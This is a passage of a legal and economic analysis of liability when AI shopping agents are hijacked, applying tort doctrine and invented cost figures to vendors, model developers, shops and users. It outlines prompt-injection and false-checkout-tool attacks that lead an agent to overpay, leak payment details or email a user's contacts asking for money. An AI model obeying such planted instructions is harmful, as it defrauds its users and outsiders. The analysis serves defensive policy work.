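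Shavell uses restaurants to illustrate a market with no liability. If diners know which kitchens are dirty, they avoid them, and restaurants clean up to keep their customers. But if diners know only the average risk of food poisoning, a restaurant that spends more on hygiene can't charge more for it, and they all stay dirty. Users of AI agents are probably closer to the diners who know only the average risk, because vendors don't generally publish how often their agents obey hostile text. This is a good reason not to leave vendors' security to competition.

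Making the seller liable may not curb the use of things that people buy once and use often. Shavell's example is a power lawn mower. If the maker pays for every injury, the price of the mower goes up, but the owner has no reason to mow less often. Similarly, if an agent is sold for a flat monthly fee, making the vendor liable would raise the fee without giving users a reason to have the agent make fewer purchases. Charging per purchase would give them a reason, though a charge of a few cents may hardly matter.

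Shavell also proves that no liability rule can lead both sides to the right level of activity when both affect the risk, because each side would have to bear the whole loss, and they can't both do so. If the vendor pays for the whole loss, for instance, the shop has no reason to consider hijackings when it decides how many advertisers' scripts to run. Shavell notes that a tax on one side's activity could solve this problem.

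### Coase's objection

Coase (1960), in *The Problem of Social Cost*, argued that if bargaining cost nothing, whom the law held liable would not affect efficiency. In his example, a rancher's cattle stray onto a neighbouring farmer's land, and a third steer would destroy $3 worth of crops. If the rancher is liable, keeping the steer costs him $3 in damages. If he isn't, the farmer will offer up to $3 to have the steer gone, so keeping it means giving up that $3. Either way, he will keep the steer only if it brings him more than $3, so the liability rule affects how much money each neighbour has but not the size of the herd.

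The same reasoning applies if the kettle shop is liable. Acting alone, the shop bears $78,000, but it would owe only $27,000 if the vendor ran its check. The shop would gain by paying the vendor anything less than $51,000 to run the check, and the vendor would gain from any payment above $20,000. Once they agreed, the vendor would run the check, the shop would drop its own precaution, and the total would fall to $47,000, the same as if the vendor had been liable.

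Coase himself called costless bargaining a very unrealistic assumption. People have to find each other, negotiate, write a contract and check that the other side complies. Users are the least able to do this here. The vendor's check would save them $43,000 in total, but that is 4.3 cents a purchase, too little for anyone to negotiate over. A very large shop could perhaps make a deal with a vendor, but a real agent visits thousands of shops and its payment check protects the customers of all of them, so each shop can wait for another one to pay. A shop that did pay would also have trouble confirming that the check was running.

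The companies could instead agree on who is liable in the technical standards they are already writing for agent payments. Wagman (2026), in *Your AI agent has a wallet. Who answers for its decisions?*, doubts that they will. Such standards work well in areas such as identity and payment messages, where everyone gains from compatible systems, but Wagman points out that every company involved would rather the loss fell on someone else.

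Bargaining can also undo a good rule. If the law makes the vendor liable, the vendor can write terms that shift the loss back to the user. A user who understood the risk would refuse those terms or insist on a lower price, but one who doesn't will click "accept". The loss then falls again on the people who take no care, and the total returns to $90,000. A rule that makes vendors liable to consumers would therefore need to stop vendors from disclaiming that liability.

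### When the attack changes

In the example so far, hostile text has persuaded the agent to overpay. Suppose thieves switch to tool substitution. A false `checkout` tool takes the payment details meant for the real one and returns a convincing receipt for $60. The thieves later use the details to steal $900. The vendor's check now prevents only 10% of thefts, because the amount is right and the shop appears to be. The shop controls its own page and can prevent 80% by loading its own tools first and restricting outside scripts. The costs are the same as before.

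The shop is now the cheapest cost avoider. It spends $15,000 and the remaining loss is $18,000, for a total of $33,000. Holding the vendor liable was clearly the best rule against the other attack, but here the vendor would save only $9,000 by spending $20,000, so it does nothing and the total is $90,000.

Real thieves would presumably use both methods. The table compares three rules, including one that makes the vendor pay for thefts by persuasion and the shop pay for thefts by substitution.

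| Who pays | All persuasion | All substitution | Half of each |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vendor pays for everything | $47,000 | $90,000 | $74,000 |
| Shop pays for everything | $78,000 | $33,000 | $55,500 |
| Vendor pays for persuasion, shop for substitution | $47,000 | $33,000 | $52,550 |

If one party has to pay for everything, the shop is the better choice when substitution makes up more than about 31% of thefts. With an even mix, though, the cheapest outcome is for both companies to take care, which a search for a single cheapest cost avoider can miss. Only the rule that varies with the attack gives both companies a reason to take care.

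Courts would find such a rule hard to apply. They would have to work out how each $900 theft happened, and many thefts would involve both methods, as the original kettle theft does. Court decisions also take years, while a new attack or a change to a browser can alter within months who is best placed to prevent a theft. For example, if browsers began to reserve tool names for a site's own code, much of what the shop does here would become unnecessary.

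Uncertainty about who will be liable also weakens everyone's incentive to take care. Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa studied accidents that either of two parties could avoid, where neither knows what care costs the other or which of them a court will hold liable. Care by one party then reduces the chance of liability for both, so each relies partly on the other and takes too little care. The invented vendor might expect half of its hijacked users to claim, and expect courts to blame the shop in half of those cases. Its check against persuasion would then prevent $63,000 of theft but save the vendor only $15,750 in payments, so the vendor wouldn't buy it.

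Dari-Mattiacci and Garoupa conclude that regulation works better than liability in this situation, because a regulator can tell each party in advance what to do. For agents, a regulator could require vendors to check payments and shops to protect their checkout tools. But it would need to know which precautions are worth their cost, and to keep revising the list as attacks changed.

### Choosing the party best placed to decide

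Calabresi and Jon Hirschoff developed a different answer to the problem of missing information in "Toward a Test for Strict Liability in Torts" (Calabresi and Hirschoff (1972), also available in Spanish in *Hacia un test para determinar la responsabilidad objetiva*). Under the usual negligence test, a court decides whether a precaution was worth its cost. Under their test, it decides only which party was in the best position to make that comparison and act on it. That party bears the loss, whether or not it chose sensibly. They think courts would usually find this easier, because a court would need to know who was better informed about the risks and the alternatives but would not have to measure the costs itself.

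Their main example is a product that very occasionally causes a user to lose a leg. A warning gives the user the odds of injury, but he can't act on them because he can't tell whether he is one of the few people at risk. The manufacturer can look for a safer product, or for a test that identifies those people, so it should pay. If such a test becomes available and the product has good substitutes, the user may become the better decision-maker. If the product is the only drug that will save the user's life, the manufacturer probably remains the better decision-maker, since knowing about the risk doesn't give the user a real choice.

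A warning that "agents may follow malicious instructions" resembles the warning about the leg. Users can't tell which shop has an altered script, so they can only avoid the risk by giving up the agent. The vendor sees attacks across many sites and can change its software or its model. Under Calabresi and Hirschoff's test, the vendor is therefore much better placed than the user to bear the loss.

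The choice between the vendor and the shop is closer. The vendor can't repair the shop's page, but it may be able to get the shop to do so. Calabresi and Hirschoff repeat the 1970 book's definition of the cheapest cost avoider as the party whom an arbitrarily chosen bearer of the loss would find it most worthwhile to "bribe" to behave differently. A vendor facing $90,000 in substitution losses would gladly pay the shop $15,000 to prevent 80% of them. Instead of negotiating with every shop, it could announce that its agent won't pay on pages with unprotected checkout tools, and shops that wanted the agent's customers would have to comply. This would work less well for a small vendor, because large shops could ignore it.

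Posner complains that Calabresi's work rests on reasoning and hardly at all on evidence. Calabresi wrote that accidents at work fell enormously after employers became liable for them without fault. Posner replies that it is unclear whether the change made any systematic difference, and that it may even have raised the injury rate by making workers less careful. He also faults Calabresi for rejecting negligence without describing a workable replacement, and cites studies which found that negligence liability reduces accidents. The same caution applies to liability for AI agents, where invented figures can show how a rule would work if companies responded as assumed, but are not evidence that companies would respond that way.

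### Proposals for AI agents

In *Governing AI Agents*, the legal scholar Noam Kolt (2025) proposes a test for agents that overlaps with Calabresi's. He starts from what he calls the "many hands" problem, in which one company designs an agent, another deploys it, someone else uses it, and each can blame the others. He would allocate liability according to each party's ability to prevent the harm and its resources to remedy it afterwards. Relevant facts would include whether a party had safety test results, whether it could change the agent's design or operation, and how much money and technical skill it had.

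Kolt prefers this approach to asking who was most to blame, because companies could answer that the agent acted on its own. He also warns against borrowing too simply from agency law, the law on people who act for others. Under that law, a person's liability for an agent's wrongs depends on how much they control the agent. Applying this rule to software could reward a vendor for not controlling its agent. In the kettle example, the vendor that checked every payment might face more liability than one that checked nothing.

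The two halves of Kolt's test can point to different companies. In the example, the model developer may well be the richest party, and it can prevent 40% of the thefts, but making it pay brings the total to $79,000. On the other hand, the threat of damages won't do much to deter a start-up vendor with no money, however cheaply it could have prevented the theft. It seems best to consider only parties with sufficient resources, and to hold liable whichever of them can prevent the loss most cheaply.

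Wagman's proposal is closer to Calabresi's. She wants the industry or lawmakers to decide in advance who bears the loss, and suggests asking who can prevent the harm at the lowest cost. She writes that no rule settles this today, so every failure is likely to end in a dispute. A clear rule would also let insurers price the risk. She is mainly concerned with agents that misjudge what their users want, such as one that books flights for the wrong weekend, but a hijacking raises the same problem because it also involves several companies that haven't agreed on who bears the loss.

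She also discusses ChatGPT Wallet, which OpenAI launched in November. It lets an agent pay merchants, but the user has to approve each purchase. Wagman expects this safeguard to disappear and thinks it should, since an agent that needs approval every time is little more than a faster checkout button. The invented figures support her view if the vendor checks payments itself. In that case, close reading by users prevents only another $5,400 of theft and takes $28,000 worth of their time. Without the vendor's check, dropping the approval step would remove a protection without replacing it.

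*Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (Darapaneni, Padmaja and Gnana Chaithra, 2026) applies Shavell's work to the companies that supply the data, models, tools and applications behind an agent. It argues for spreading liability more widely, because where several parties can each reduce the harm, any party that isn't liable will invest too little in preventing it. It also argues that no jurisdiction has yet allocated this liability deliberately. The case for spreading liability fits the mixed attack, where both the vendor and the shop should take care. It fits the persuasion attack less well, because there the developer's extra training would cost more than it saved.

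*Efficiency, Fairness, and the Externalization of Reasonable Risks*, an article in the South Carolina Law Review, would instead keep negligence for harm to people who dealt with the defendant voluntarily and divide the loss by causal responsibility when the victim is an outsider. A user whose agent is hijacked chose the vendor and the shop but has probably never heard of the script supplier, so one theft could fall under both rules.

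Kolt's notes record two further disagreements. Miriam Buiten argues that developers and users should share liability for autonomous systems because neither has complete control. In the kettle example, a developer liable for half the loss would save only $18,000 by spending $25,000 on training, so it would not pay for the training. Mark Lemley and Bryan Casey raise a difficulty for every proposal based on incentives. They argue that the law can deter behaviour efficiently only if people can predict that behaviour, and a machine may reach its goal in ways its makers never considered. Hijacking is somewhat more predictable. A vendor may not know what the next malicious message will contain, but it knows that some will arrive, and it can compare a $900 payment with a request for a $60 kettle without having seen the message.

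## When a developer, agent vendor or website is negligent

To win a negligence claim in the United States, the kettle buyer would have to prove that the defendant owed a duty of care, that it took too little care, that this caused the loss, and that courts award damages for that kind of loss. State courts made most of these rules, so the details vary by state.

A duty of care is often easy to establish. *AB 316 (Krell)*, the California Senate Judiciary Committee's (2025) analysis of a bill on AI lawsuits, gives the state's general rule that people are responsible for injuries they cause through a lack of ordinary care. Duty is harder to establish when a thief hijacks an agent, because courts don't usually require anyone to protect other people from criminals. They make exceptions for defendants who have a special relationship with the victim, as a hotel has with its guests, and for defendants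 whose own actions exposed the victim to the crime. The agent vendor arguably exposed the buyer to the thief by selling software that acts on strangers' text and letting users link it to their bank accounts. The shop arguably did so by putting an advertiser's script on its checkout page. The case against the model developer is weaker if another company decided what the model could spend.

### The price of reasonable care

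American lawyers often explain breach of duty with a formula from a case about a barge. In January 1944, workers from a tug in New York harbour improperly adjusted the mooring lines of several barges, including the *Anna C*. Six barges drifted away, a tanker's propeller made a hole in the *Anna C*, and it sank with its cargo of flour. Tugs nearby had pumps that could have kept it afloat, but its attendant had gone ashore the evening before, so nobody noticed the leak.

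The appeal judge Learned Hand had to decide whether the barge's owner should have had someone on board. Hand (1947), in *United States v. Carroll Towing Co*, reasoned that this depended on the probability P that the barge would break loose, the injury L that would result, and the burden B of adequate precautions. Leaving out a precaution is negligent if

B < P × L

In United States v. Carroll Towing Co., Judge Learned Hand held that the owner of a barge in a crowded wartime harbour should have kept an attendant aboard during working hours. The attendant's absence therefore reduced what the owner could recover for the sinking.

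In the invented example, thieves hijack one purchase in 10,000 and take $900, so the expected loss (P × L) is 9 cents a purchase. The vendor's payment check would prevent 6.3 cents of that loss, so its cost of 2 cents a purchase should be compared with 6.3 cents rather than 9. Over a year, the check would cost $20,000 and prevent $63,000 of theft, which makes a vendor that leaves it out negligent by a wide margin.

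A vendor that runs the check has taken reasonable care, so it owes nothing for the 30 thefts the check fails to stop. The 30 users bear those losses themselves, at $900 each and $27,000 in total.

The burden includes lost usefulness as well as money. A vendor could reasonably decline to use the classifier that Ying and colleagues tested, which stopped many attacks but left agents failing most of their tasks.

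Whether the developer and the shop are negligent depends on what the vendor does, as the table shows.

| Defendant | Yearly cost of precaution | Theft prevented if nobody else takes care | Theft prevented if the vendor checks payments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Agent vendor | $20,000 | $63,000 | n/a |
| Model developer | $25,000 | $36,000 | $10,800 |
| Shop | $15,000 | $27,000 | $8,100 |

If nobody takes care, a court could find all three companies negligent. If the vendor checks payments, the developer's and the shop's precautions cost more than they save, so leaving them out is reasonable. The vendor can't justify leaving out its check in the same way, because even if the developer, the shop and the users all took every precaution, thieves would still take $30,240, and the check would prevent $21,168 of that for $20,000.

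Courts generally let people assume that others will be careful, unless there is reason to expect otherwise. In *Carroll Towing*, Hand thought the haste and bustle of the harbour made careless work foreseeable. A shop that serves dozens of agents probably can't assume that every vendor checks payments. On these figures, the shop should take its own precaution if more than about 37% of purchases come through agents whose vendors don't.

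A real court would have much rougher numbers. The vendor's logs are the best evidence of how often hijackings happen. A user could demand them during the lawsuit, but hiring experts to interpret them would cost far more than $900, so suing makes financial sense only if many users do it together.

### Custom and published guidance

A vendor might defend itself by showing that none of its competitors check payments either. The leading case on that defence is the Second Circuit's *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), another of Hand's opinions, excerpted in Whitney's *Economics 319*. The tugs in the case lost their barges in a storm, and working radios would have let their crews hear the weather warnings. Only one company supplied its tugs with radios, and the others relied on sets that crew members had bought themselves. Hand found that a good radio cost little and gave great protection. He wrote that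 "a whole calling may have unduly lagged" in adopting new devices, and that courts must ultimately decide what care requires.

Custom is still useful evidence, since what most companies do is usually reasonable. In *Carroll Towing*, Hand accepted that custom might settle whether a barge needs an attendant at night. But he also cited an 1843 decision in which a judge held a schooner's owners liable for leaving nobody aboard, even though that was the custom in the harbour.

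Browser agents are so new that published guidance may matter more than industry custom. Chrome for Developers advises vendors to ask the user before important actions, and a vendor that ignored this advice would find it hard to justify a $900 payment that nobody confirmed. A vendor that followed the guidance could still lose. The guidance doesn't mention a spending cap, for example, but under *The T.J. Hooper* a court could find a vendor careless for not offering one, even if no other vendor did.

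To judge whether a shop was careless with outside scripts, a court could look to PCI DSS, the payment card industry's security standard. Since March 2025, it has generally required shops that take card details on their own pages to approve each script on those pages and check that nobody has altered it. The rule was written with human shoppers in mind, but a shop that broke it would probably look just as careless if a thief used the script to fool an agent.

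### Proving what caused the loss

The user must show that reasonable care would, more likely than not, have prevented the theft. This all-or-nothing test can produce odd results when the only evidence is statistical. The vendor's check would have stopped 70% of thefts, so each of the 100 victims can show that it would probably have stopped theirs, and the vendor owes them $90,000 in total. The shop's precaution would have stopped only 30%, so no victim can show that it would probably have prevented their theft, and the shop owes nothing.

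The test can strengthen the vendor's incentive to take care. If only 30 of the 100 victims sue, a vendor without the check owes them $27,000, while a vendor that spends $20,000 on the check owes nothing, so the vendor would buy it. Under strict liability it would not, because the check would reduce its payments by only $18,900. The advantage disappears if the logs are good enough to show which thefts the check would have missed, because the careless vendor then owes only $18,900 under negligence too. It also disappears if fewer than about 22% of victims sue, which is quite possible when each of them has to prove carelessness.

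The evidence is better in the kettle case. Comparing the script with an approved version would have prevented the theft, and the vendor's check probably would have too. The developer has a stronger argument against liability, since nobody can be sure whether further training would have made the model refuse.

Each company will also argue that the thief, not its own carelessness, caused the loss. Lawyers call an event that ends a defendant's responsibility for a loss a superseding cause. But under the American Law Institute's Restatement (Second) of Torts, a summary of case law that many courts follow, a crime doesn't end the defendant's liability if the likelihood of that crime is what made the defendant's conduct careless. For example, a caretaker who leaves a warehouse unlocked can't avoid liability by blaming the burglar.

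Hand's survey of earlier barge cases includes two in which other people untied the boat. In one, boys maliciously cast loose a boat that had no watchman, and a judge cleared the owner when it hit another vessel. In the other, a barge's attendant went ashore for breakfast and dockworkers cast off some of the lines. The court found his absence a fault, because he must have known that the dockworkers were likely to do this. A hijacking looks more like the second case, because people are known to try to steal payments, which is why payment checks exist. The match isn't perfect, since the dockworkers weren't criminals.

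*Dittman v. UPMC* (2018), a data theft case, is a closer comparison. Criminals stole the personal details of about 62,000 current and former employees of a medical centre and used some of this data to file false tax returns. Pennsylvania's Supreme Court let the employees' negligence claim proceed. It reasoned that the employer had collected the data and allegedly stored it without adequate security, so a theft was within the risk it had created.

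The chain of causation can still break when the crime is of a different kind. Suppose the altered script makes the agent reveal the user's address, and a burglar buys the address and breaks in a year later. The shop's carelessness contributed to the burglary, but a court could well find the burglary too remote from the risks that shops check their scripts to prevent.

### Warnings and the autonomy defence

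If a vendor warns its users that nobody can fully prevent prompt injection, the warning weakens any argument that the crime was unforeseeable, but probably only slightly. The NCSC and Google have published similar warnings, so even a vendor that stayed silent could hardly claim it didn't know about the risk.

The warning helps the vendor answer a complaint that it concealed the risk, but it doesn't excuse the missing payment check. No defence is perfect, but that explains only the 30 thefts the check would have missed. The warning also reduces the danger only if users can act on it, and in the example, reading every confirmation closely would take time worth more to them than the money it saved. A vendor would do better to advise users to link a low-limit card instead of their main bank account, since that would reduce the loss with little effort.

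California has removed another possible defence. Under AB 316, which took effect in January 2026 as section 1714.46 of the California Civil Code, a defendant who developed, modified or used an AI system that allegedly caused harm may not argue that the AI caused the harm autonomously. The committee's analysis found no case in which that argument had succeeded, but described an attempt. Air Canada's chatbot wrongly told a passenger that he could claim a bereavement discount after his flight, and the airline argued that the chatbot was a separate legal entity responsible for its own actions. A Canadian tribunal rejected this and ordered the airline to pay C$812.02.

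AB 316 probably matters more when an agent misbehaves on its own than when it is hijacked. The statute stops a vendor from blaming its agent for an unprompted purchase. If the agent was hijacked, though, the vendor would rather blame the hijacker, and it still can, because the statute preserves evidence about causation, foreseeability and the fault of others. Two business groups, TechNet and the California Chamber of Commerce, had objected that an earlier draft might exclude such evidence, and the final version names all three subjects. The user still has to prove every element of the claim.

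### When the only loss is money

A user who proves duty, breach and causation can still lose because of the economic loss rule. Courts often refuse negligence damages for a purely financial loss, one that doesn't result from injury to a person or damage to property. The rule wouldn't apply if a hijacked agent turned off a freezer and spoiled the food in it. The $900 taken from the kettle buyer's account is likely to count as a purely financial loss.

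Courts worry that such claims would have no natural limit. In the *Southern California Gas Leak Cases* (2019), a leak drove thousands of people from their homes near Los Angeles, and local businesses sued the gas company for lost income. California's Supreme Court rejected the claims, partly because it saw no workable way to decide which businesses were close enough to be compensated. Hijackings raise this concern much less, since each theft has an identifiable victim and a definite amount.

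The rule affects each defendant differently. The user has a contract with the vendor, and many courts would limit the user to claims under that contract, whose terms may exclude them. The developer often has no relationship with the user, so the rule may well block the claim. The shop falls between the two. California makes an exception for special relationships, and one factor is whether the defendant's transaction was meant to benefit the person who lost money. A customer at the checkout has a better argument for this than a business near a gas leak, even though the sale never went through.

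Other states have their own exceptions. In *Dittman*, the Pennsylvania court held that the rule doesn't block a claim when the duty to take care exists independently of any contract. A user there could argue that a vendor with access to their bank account has such a duty.

Where no exception applies, negligence law gives the vendor little reason to take care. Even if everyone agrees that omitting the $20,000 check was careless, a vendor that owes no damages saves money by omitting it, and users keep losing $90,000 a year.

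### What the website did wrong

The owner of a malicious website commits fraud by registering a false tool. The user doesn't have to prove carelessness, and the economic loss rule usually doesn't protect someone who lies to get money. This legal claim is strong, but it is usually worthless because the owner has disappeared, so the user will then turn to the vendor or the developer.

The kettle shop is honest, but a thief compromised its page. The user's case against the shop depends on what it could reasonably have done about the script. A large retailer with security staff would have trouble justifying why it let advertising code run unchecked on its checkout page. A small shop on a rented e-commerce platform may have had no practical control over the code. The script supplier, whose systems the thief broke into, may have been more careless than either, but it has had no dealings with the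 user, so the economic loss rule is again an obstacle.

Suppose instead that the page is secure, but a customer's review contains instructions to agents and the shop's review tool returns it. Section 230 of the Communications Decency Act, a 1996 federal law, generally prevents courts from treating a website as the publisher of what other people post there. In *Zeran v. America Online* (1997), a federal appeals court applied this protection even though the company knew about the posts. A shop could therefore escape liability for a hostile review that it failed to screen, even if someone had reported it.

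The user could reply that the fault lay in the shop's tool, which passed strangers' text to agents without labelling it as untrusted. In *Lemmon v. Snap* (2021), the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, let parents sue over a feature of the Snapchat app because their claim concerned the company's own design. It is uncertain whether judges would treat a missing label the same way. If they don't, the shop has no legal reason to screen reviews, even though it could do so more cheaply than the agents that visit it.

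### Agents that the website did not invite

A shop that registers tools through WebMCP has plainly invited agents, but other websites, such as Amazon, want to keep them out. Amazon told the AI company Perplexity that its AI products were not allowed to use the store before Perplexity released Comet, a browser with a built-in shopping assistant. Ropes & Gray's *Tool or Intruder* (2026) adds that Perplexity declined to use an identifier that would have let Amazon recognise and block the assistant. Amazon sued Perplexity in November 2025 and won a temporary ban in March 2026 under federal and Californian laws against hacking.

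On 4 August, the Ninth Circuit lifted Amazon's injunction against Perplexity's AI shopping assistant. *Amazon loses injunction blocking Perplexity's AI shopping agent* (Rijo, 2026) explains that the assistant sends screenshots from the user's browser to Perplexity's servers and receives instructions on where to go next. The judges concluded that the user, not Perplexity, "accesses" Amazon's computers, and that the assistant is a tool, not a person, under the statute. Amazon asked for a rehearing, but the court left the ruling in place on 10 September, according to MediaPost's *Appeals Court Again Rejects Amazon Bid To Block Perplexity* (2026).

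This reasoning could help a user whose agent is hijacked, because if the user is the one visiting the shop, the shop owes them the same ordinary care as any other customer. However, McCarthy (2026), in *Ninth Circuit Lifts Restrictions on Agentic AI Accessing Amazon*, quotes the judges as limiting their decision to the meaning of "access" and leaving tort claims open. Comet's assistant, unlike a hijacked agent, was also doing what its users had asked.

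The judges added that Amazon may still regulate access through its terms of service, and Amazon has since turned to contract law. Its amended complaint, filed on 21 September, also accuses Perplexity of misleading the appeals court (Constantin, 2026, *Amazon blocks Muse and takes Perplexity back to court*). Amazon had just blocked Muse, a Meta agent that Amazon says doesn't identify itself while browsing. IAPP's *Amazon Perplexity dispute raises questions over AI agent liability* points out that Amazon's conditions on agents are addressed to its users, so a customer who sends an agent may be the one breaking them.

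The shop might still owe a duty of care to a customer who broke its terms. Landowners traditionally owed trespassers very little, but California's Supreme Court abandoned that approach in *Rowland v. Christian* (1968), and courts there now treat a visitor's status as only one consideration. A court could sensibly distinguish between precautions by whom they protect. Checking scripts protects human shoppers too, so the shop should do it whether or not it welcomes agents. But labelling a tool's output helps only agents, so a shop that had banned them could fairly say it had no reason to add labels.

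The Amazon case does not decide who pays for a hijacking, and there may not yet be a ruling that does. The Ninth Circuit wrote in August that there was "little to no existing caselaw" on how to assign responsibility for AI agents. Neither McCarthy nor WSGR Data Advisor's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026) mentions a decision on a hijacked agent. A small claims court could have decided such a case unnoticed, but its ruling wouldn't bind other courts.

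### When the agent harms someone else

Suppose the false `checkout` tool also tells the agent to email the user's contacts and ask them to help with the deposit, and a cousin sends $300 to the thief. The cousin never chose the agent, visited the shop or accepted anyone's terms.

The cousin could sue the user, but would have to show that the user was careless. Someone who picks a well-known agent and asks it to buy a kettle probably wasn't. The cousin might instead argue that the agent should be treated as the user's employee, since employers are generally liable for an employee's carelessness at work even when they aren't at fault themselves. That would be difficult if courts followed the Ninth Circuit in regarding agents as tools. AB 316 also covers people who use AI, so a Californian user couldn't defend the claim by saying that the agent acted on its own, but could still blame the thief.

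In comments published with McCarthy's article, the law professor Eric Goldman asks where the Amazon ruling leaves users if the software company isn't the one acting. He reads the opinion as inviting courts to examine what the company does to help its users, and expects a company that does enough to become the legally relevant actor. Nobody yet knows how much help is enough. The test in *Carroll Towing* may be easier to apply, because it depends on the precautions a company could have taken. If a vendor's software could have held back a mass email asking for money, the vendor could easily have protected the cousin.

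The calculation of reasonable care should also include outsiders' losses. Most of the cases Hand reviewed concerned barges that had drifted into other people's vessels, and he counted that damage in L. If each hijacking costs outsiders another $300, the yearly harm without precautions rises from $90,000 to $120,000. A vendor check that stopped 70% of that harm would then prevent $84,000 a year.

The cousin is better placed than the user in contract, because the vendor's terms can't bind someone who never agreed to them. But the loss is purely financial, and the cousin has no relationship with the vendor or the shop that might justify an exception to the economic loss rule. If the hijacked agent had unlocked the cousin's front door and a burglar had got in that way, the cousin could sue over the burglary more easily than over the missing $300.

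## When the user's own carelessness counts

When a user sues a vendor for carelessness, the vendor will often reply that the user was careless too. The user may have linked a main bank account, set no spending limit, and approved a $900 payment for a $60 kettle. The traditional rule for careless claimants comes from an 1809 case about a riding accident, and most American states have since softened it.

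### From a complete bar to a shared loss

In *Butterfield v. Forrester*, a King's Bench case, Forrester had put a pole across part of a road in Derby while repairing his house, leaving another way through. One August evening, Butterfield rode into the pole as fast as his horse could go and was badly hurt. A witness said there was still enough light to see it from 100 yards away. The trial judge told the jury to find for Forrester if a rider taking ordinary care could have avoided the pole, and the jury found for him. Lord Ellenborough upheld the verdict, saying that a claim could succeed only if the defendant's fault had created the obstruction and the claimant had used ordinary care to avoid it. Butterfield therefore got nothing, even if Forrester was also at fault.

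This rule is called contributory negligence. Open Casebook's *Contributory and Comparative Fault* (2013), from a torts course, describes it as a full negligence case in which the claimant is their own victim. The vendor must therefore prove that the user took too little care and that this contributed to the loss. If a user foolishly shared a bank password but the thief never used it, sharing it doesn't defeat the user's claim.

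Courts found the complete bar harsh and made exceptions. In *Davies v. Mann* (1842), a man had left his donkey on a road with its front feet tied, and a wagon ran it over. The owner won because the driver could still have avoided the animal. Under this "last clear chance" rule, the claimant's carelessness doesn't count if it left them helpless and the defendant then carelessly failed to prevent the harm. A hijacking can follow the same sequence. Once the user taps "approve", they may be unable to stop the payment, while the vendor's software can still compare it with the user's request. The vendor might argue that it didn't know of the danger because its software never made the comparison.

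In the 1960s and 1970s, American law began moving towards comparative negligence, which reduces the claimant's compensation by their share of the fault. A user who carelessly taps "approve", loses $900 and is found 20% at fault would collect $720. *Forms of comparative negligence*, a textbook supplement, lists three versions. Under the pure version, which California uses, even a user who is 60% at fault for the same loss collects $360. Modified versions bar the claim once the user's share of the fault reaches half or, in some versions, exceeds half. The slight-gross version allows a claim only if the user's fault was slight compared with the defendant's. Alabama, Maryland, North Carolina and Virginia still generally bar the claim if the user was at fault at all, so the user who was 20% at fault could collect nothing there.

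Assumption of risk is a separate defence that applies when the claimant knew about a danger and chose to face it. In *Murphy v. Steeplechase Amusement Co.* (1929), a young man watched people tumble on a moving belt at Coney Island, stepped on, fell and broke his kneecap. New York's highest court rejected his claim because he had seen what the ride did. A kettle buyer who has read only a general warning about agents knows much less about the danger than Murphy did. A vendor could try to write the defence into its terms of service, but courts sometimes refuse to enforce such terms against consumers.

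### How the rules affect care on both sides

*Forms of comparative negligence* sets out what a careless party owes under the pure version. If D is the loss and s is the vendor's share of the fault, the vendor owes:

- D if the vendor was careless and the user was careful
- sD if both were careless
- nothing if the vendor was careful, whatever the user did

The complete bar is the same, except that the vendor also owes nothing when both were careless.

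In the invented example, a negligence rule with either version of the defence leads to the lowest total cost, $47,000 a year. The vendor runs its payment check, while users don't read every approval and bear the remaining $27,000. Strict liability with a contributory negligence defence produces the same total, but the vendor pays the $27,000. *Liability for AI Agents* (Herbosch, 2025) likewise notes that either defence can lead both sides to take the right amount of care, though the rules may differ in their running costs and in how much risky activity they encourage.

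This assumes that courts know what a careful user would do. Suppose a court wrongly decides that careful users read every approval. Few people would hear of the decision or change their habits, so almost every victim would count as careless. Under the complete bar, the vendor would then owe nothing with or without the check, so it would drop the check and the total would rise to $90,000.

Comparative negligence makes this mistake much less damaging. If courts put 20% of the blame on users, a vendor without the check still owes $72,000 of the $90,000, so it keeps running the check, which costs $20,000. It would drop the check only if the users' share rose above about 78%. If only 30 of the 100 victims sue, that threshold falls to about 26%.

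### How blameworthy different users are

Approving a purchase without reading it is the most forgivable mistake a user can make. Reading every confirmation costs $28,000 and prevents at most $18,000 of theft, so not reading is reasonable under Hand's formula. The $28,000 is also a low estimate, since it allows only 2.8 cents a purchase, or about five seconds for someone whose time is worth $20 an hour. Hossain, Shayoni and colleagues (2026), in *When a Permitted Action Completes a Forbidden Workflow*, timed people approving an agent's actions. The median decision took 16 seconds with a conventional prompt and 33 seconds with one that gave enough detail to judge the action properly. At $20 an hour, the extra 17 seconds cost about 9 cents, which is as much as the entire expected loss from theft per purchase.

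Giving an agent unlimited spending power is harder to excuse, because setting a limit takes a minute and protects every purchase. In the example, someone who makes 50 purchases a year faces an expected loss of $4.50, which a $100 limit would reduce to 50 cents at most. But if the vendor hid the setting or made "unlimited" the default, the vendor should bear most of the fault, since it could have protected all its customers by changing one line of code.

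Whether sharing a bank password is careless depends on how the user shares it. A user who enters it in the field the vendor provides for it is using the product as designed, so the vendor has little basis for calling that careless. Pasting it into a conversation with the agent is more careless, because instructions on a hostile page could then cause the agent to reveal it.

A user who fails to report a loss promptly is responsible only for what happens afterwards. Courts generally refuse damages for losses that the victim could reasonably have avoided once the first harm was done. Suppose the user sees the $900 payment, does nothing for a month, and the thief takes another $900. The delay should affect only the claim for the second payment, unless a quick call would have let the bank recover the first.

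Ignoring a specific warning is usually the most blameworthy kind of carelessness. For example, an agent might display, "You asked for a $60 kettle. This payment is $900 and goes to a company other than the shop." The vendor has already made the comparison, and the user needs only a few seconds to act on it. A user who approves the payment anyway comes close to assuming the risk. A general notice that agents can make mistakes shouldn't have the same effect, because users can't act on it.

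This ranking matters mostly for claims against vendors and shops. Under US federal payment law, a consumer's carelessness doesn't raise their liability for an unauthorised transaction. British rules on payment fraud, however, hold customers to a standard of caution.

### How often people catch a bad action

A user who approves a hijacked payment is less to blame if other people usually miss such payments too, and in most experiments people miss a great many. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) describes a test in which 1,053 paid testers used the company's programming agent. Partway through each session, the organisers replaced the text of one permission request with a clearly dangerous command. Only 13.6% of the testers rejected it, while an automated checker blocked 89% of the same commands. The testers caught about 17% of the commands early in a session and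 about 5% after answering 50 or more requests.

Anthropic was explaining why it had replaced these requests with the automated checker, so it had an interest in the result. The testers weren't working on their own projects and had little to lose. Anthropic's data from real use support the same conclusion, though. Users approve 97% of permission requests, most of which are presumably harmless, but reject 39% of the plans the agent presents. People seem to exercise judgment when the question is worth their attention.

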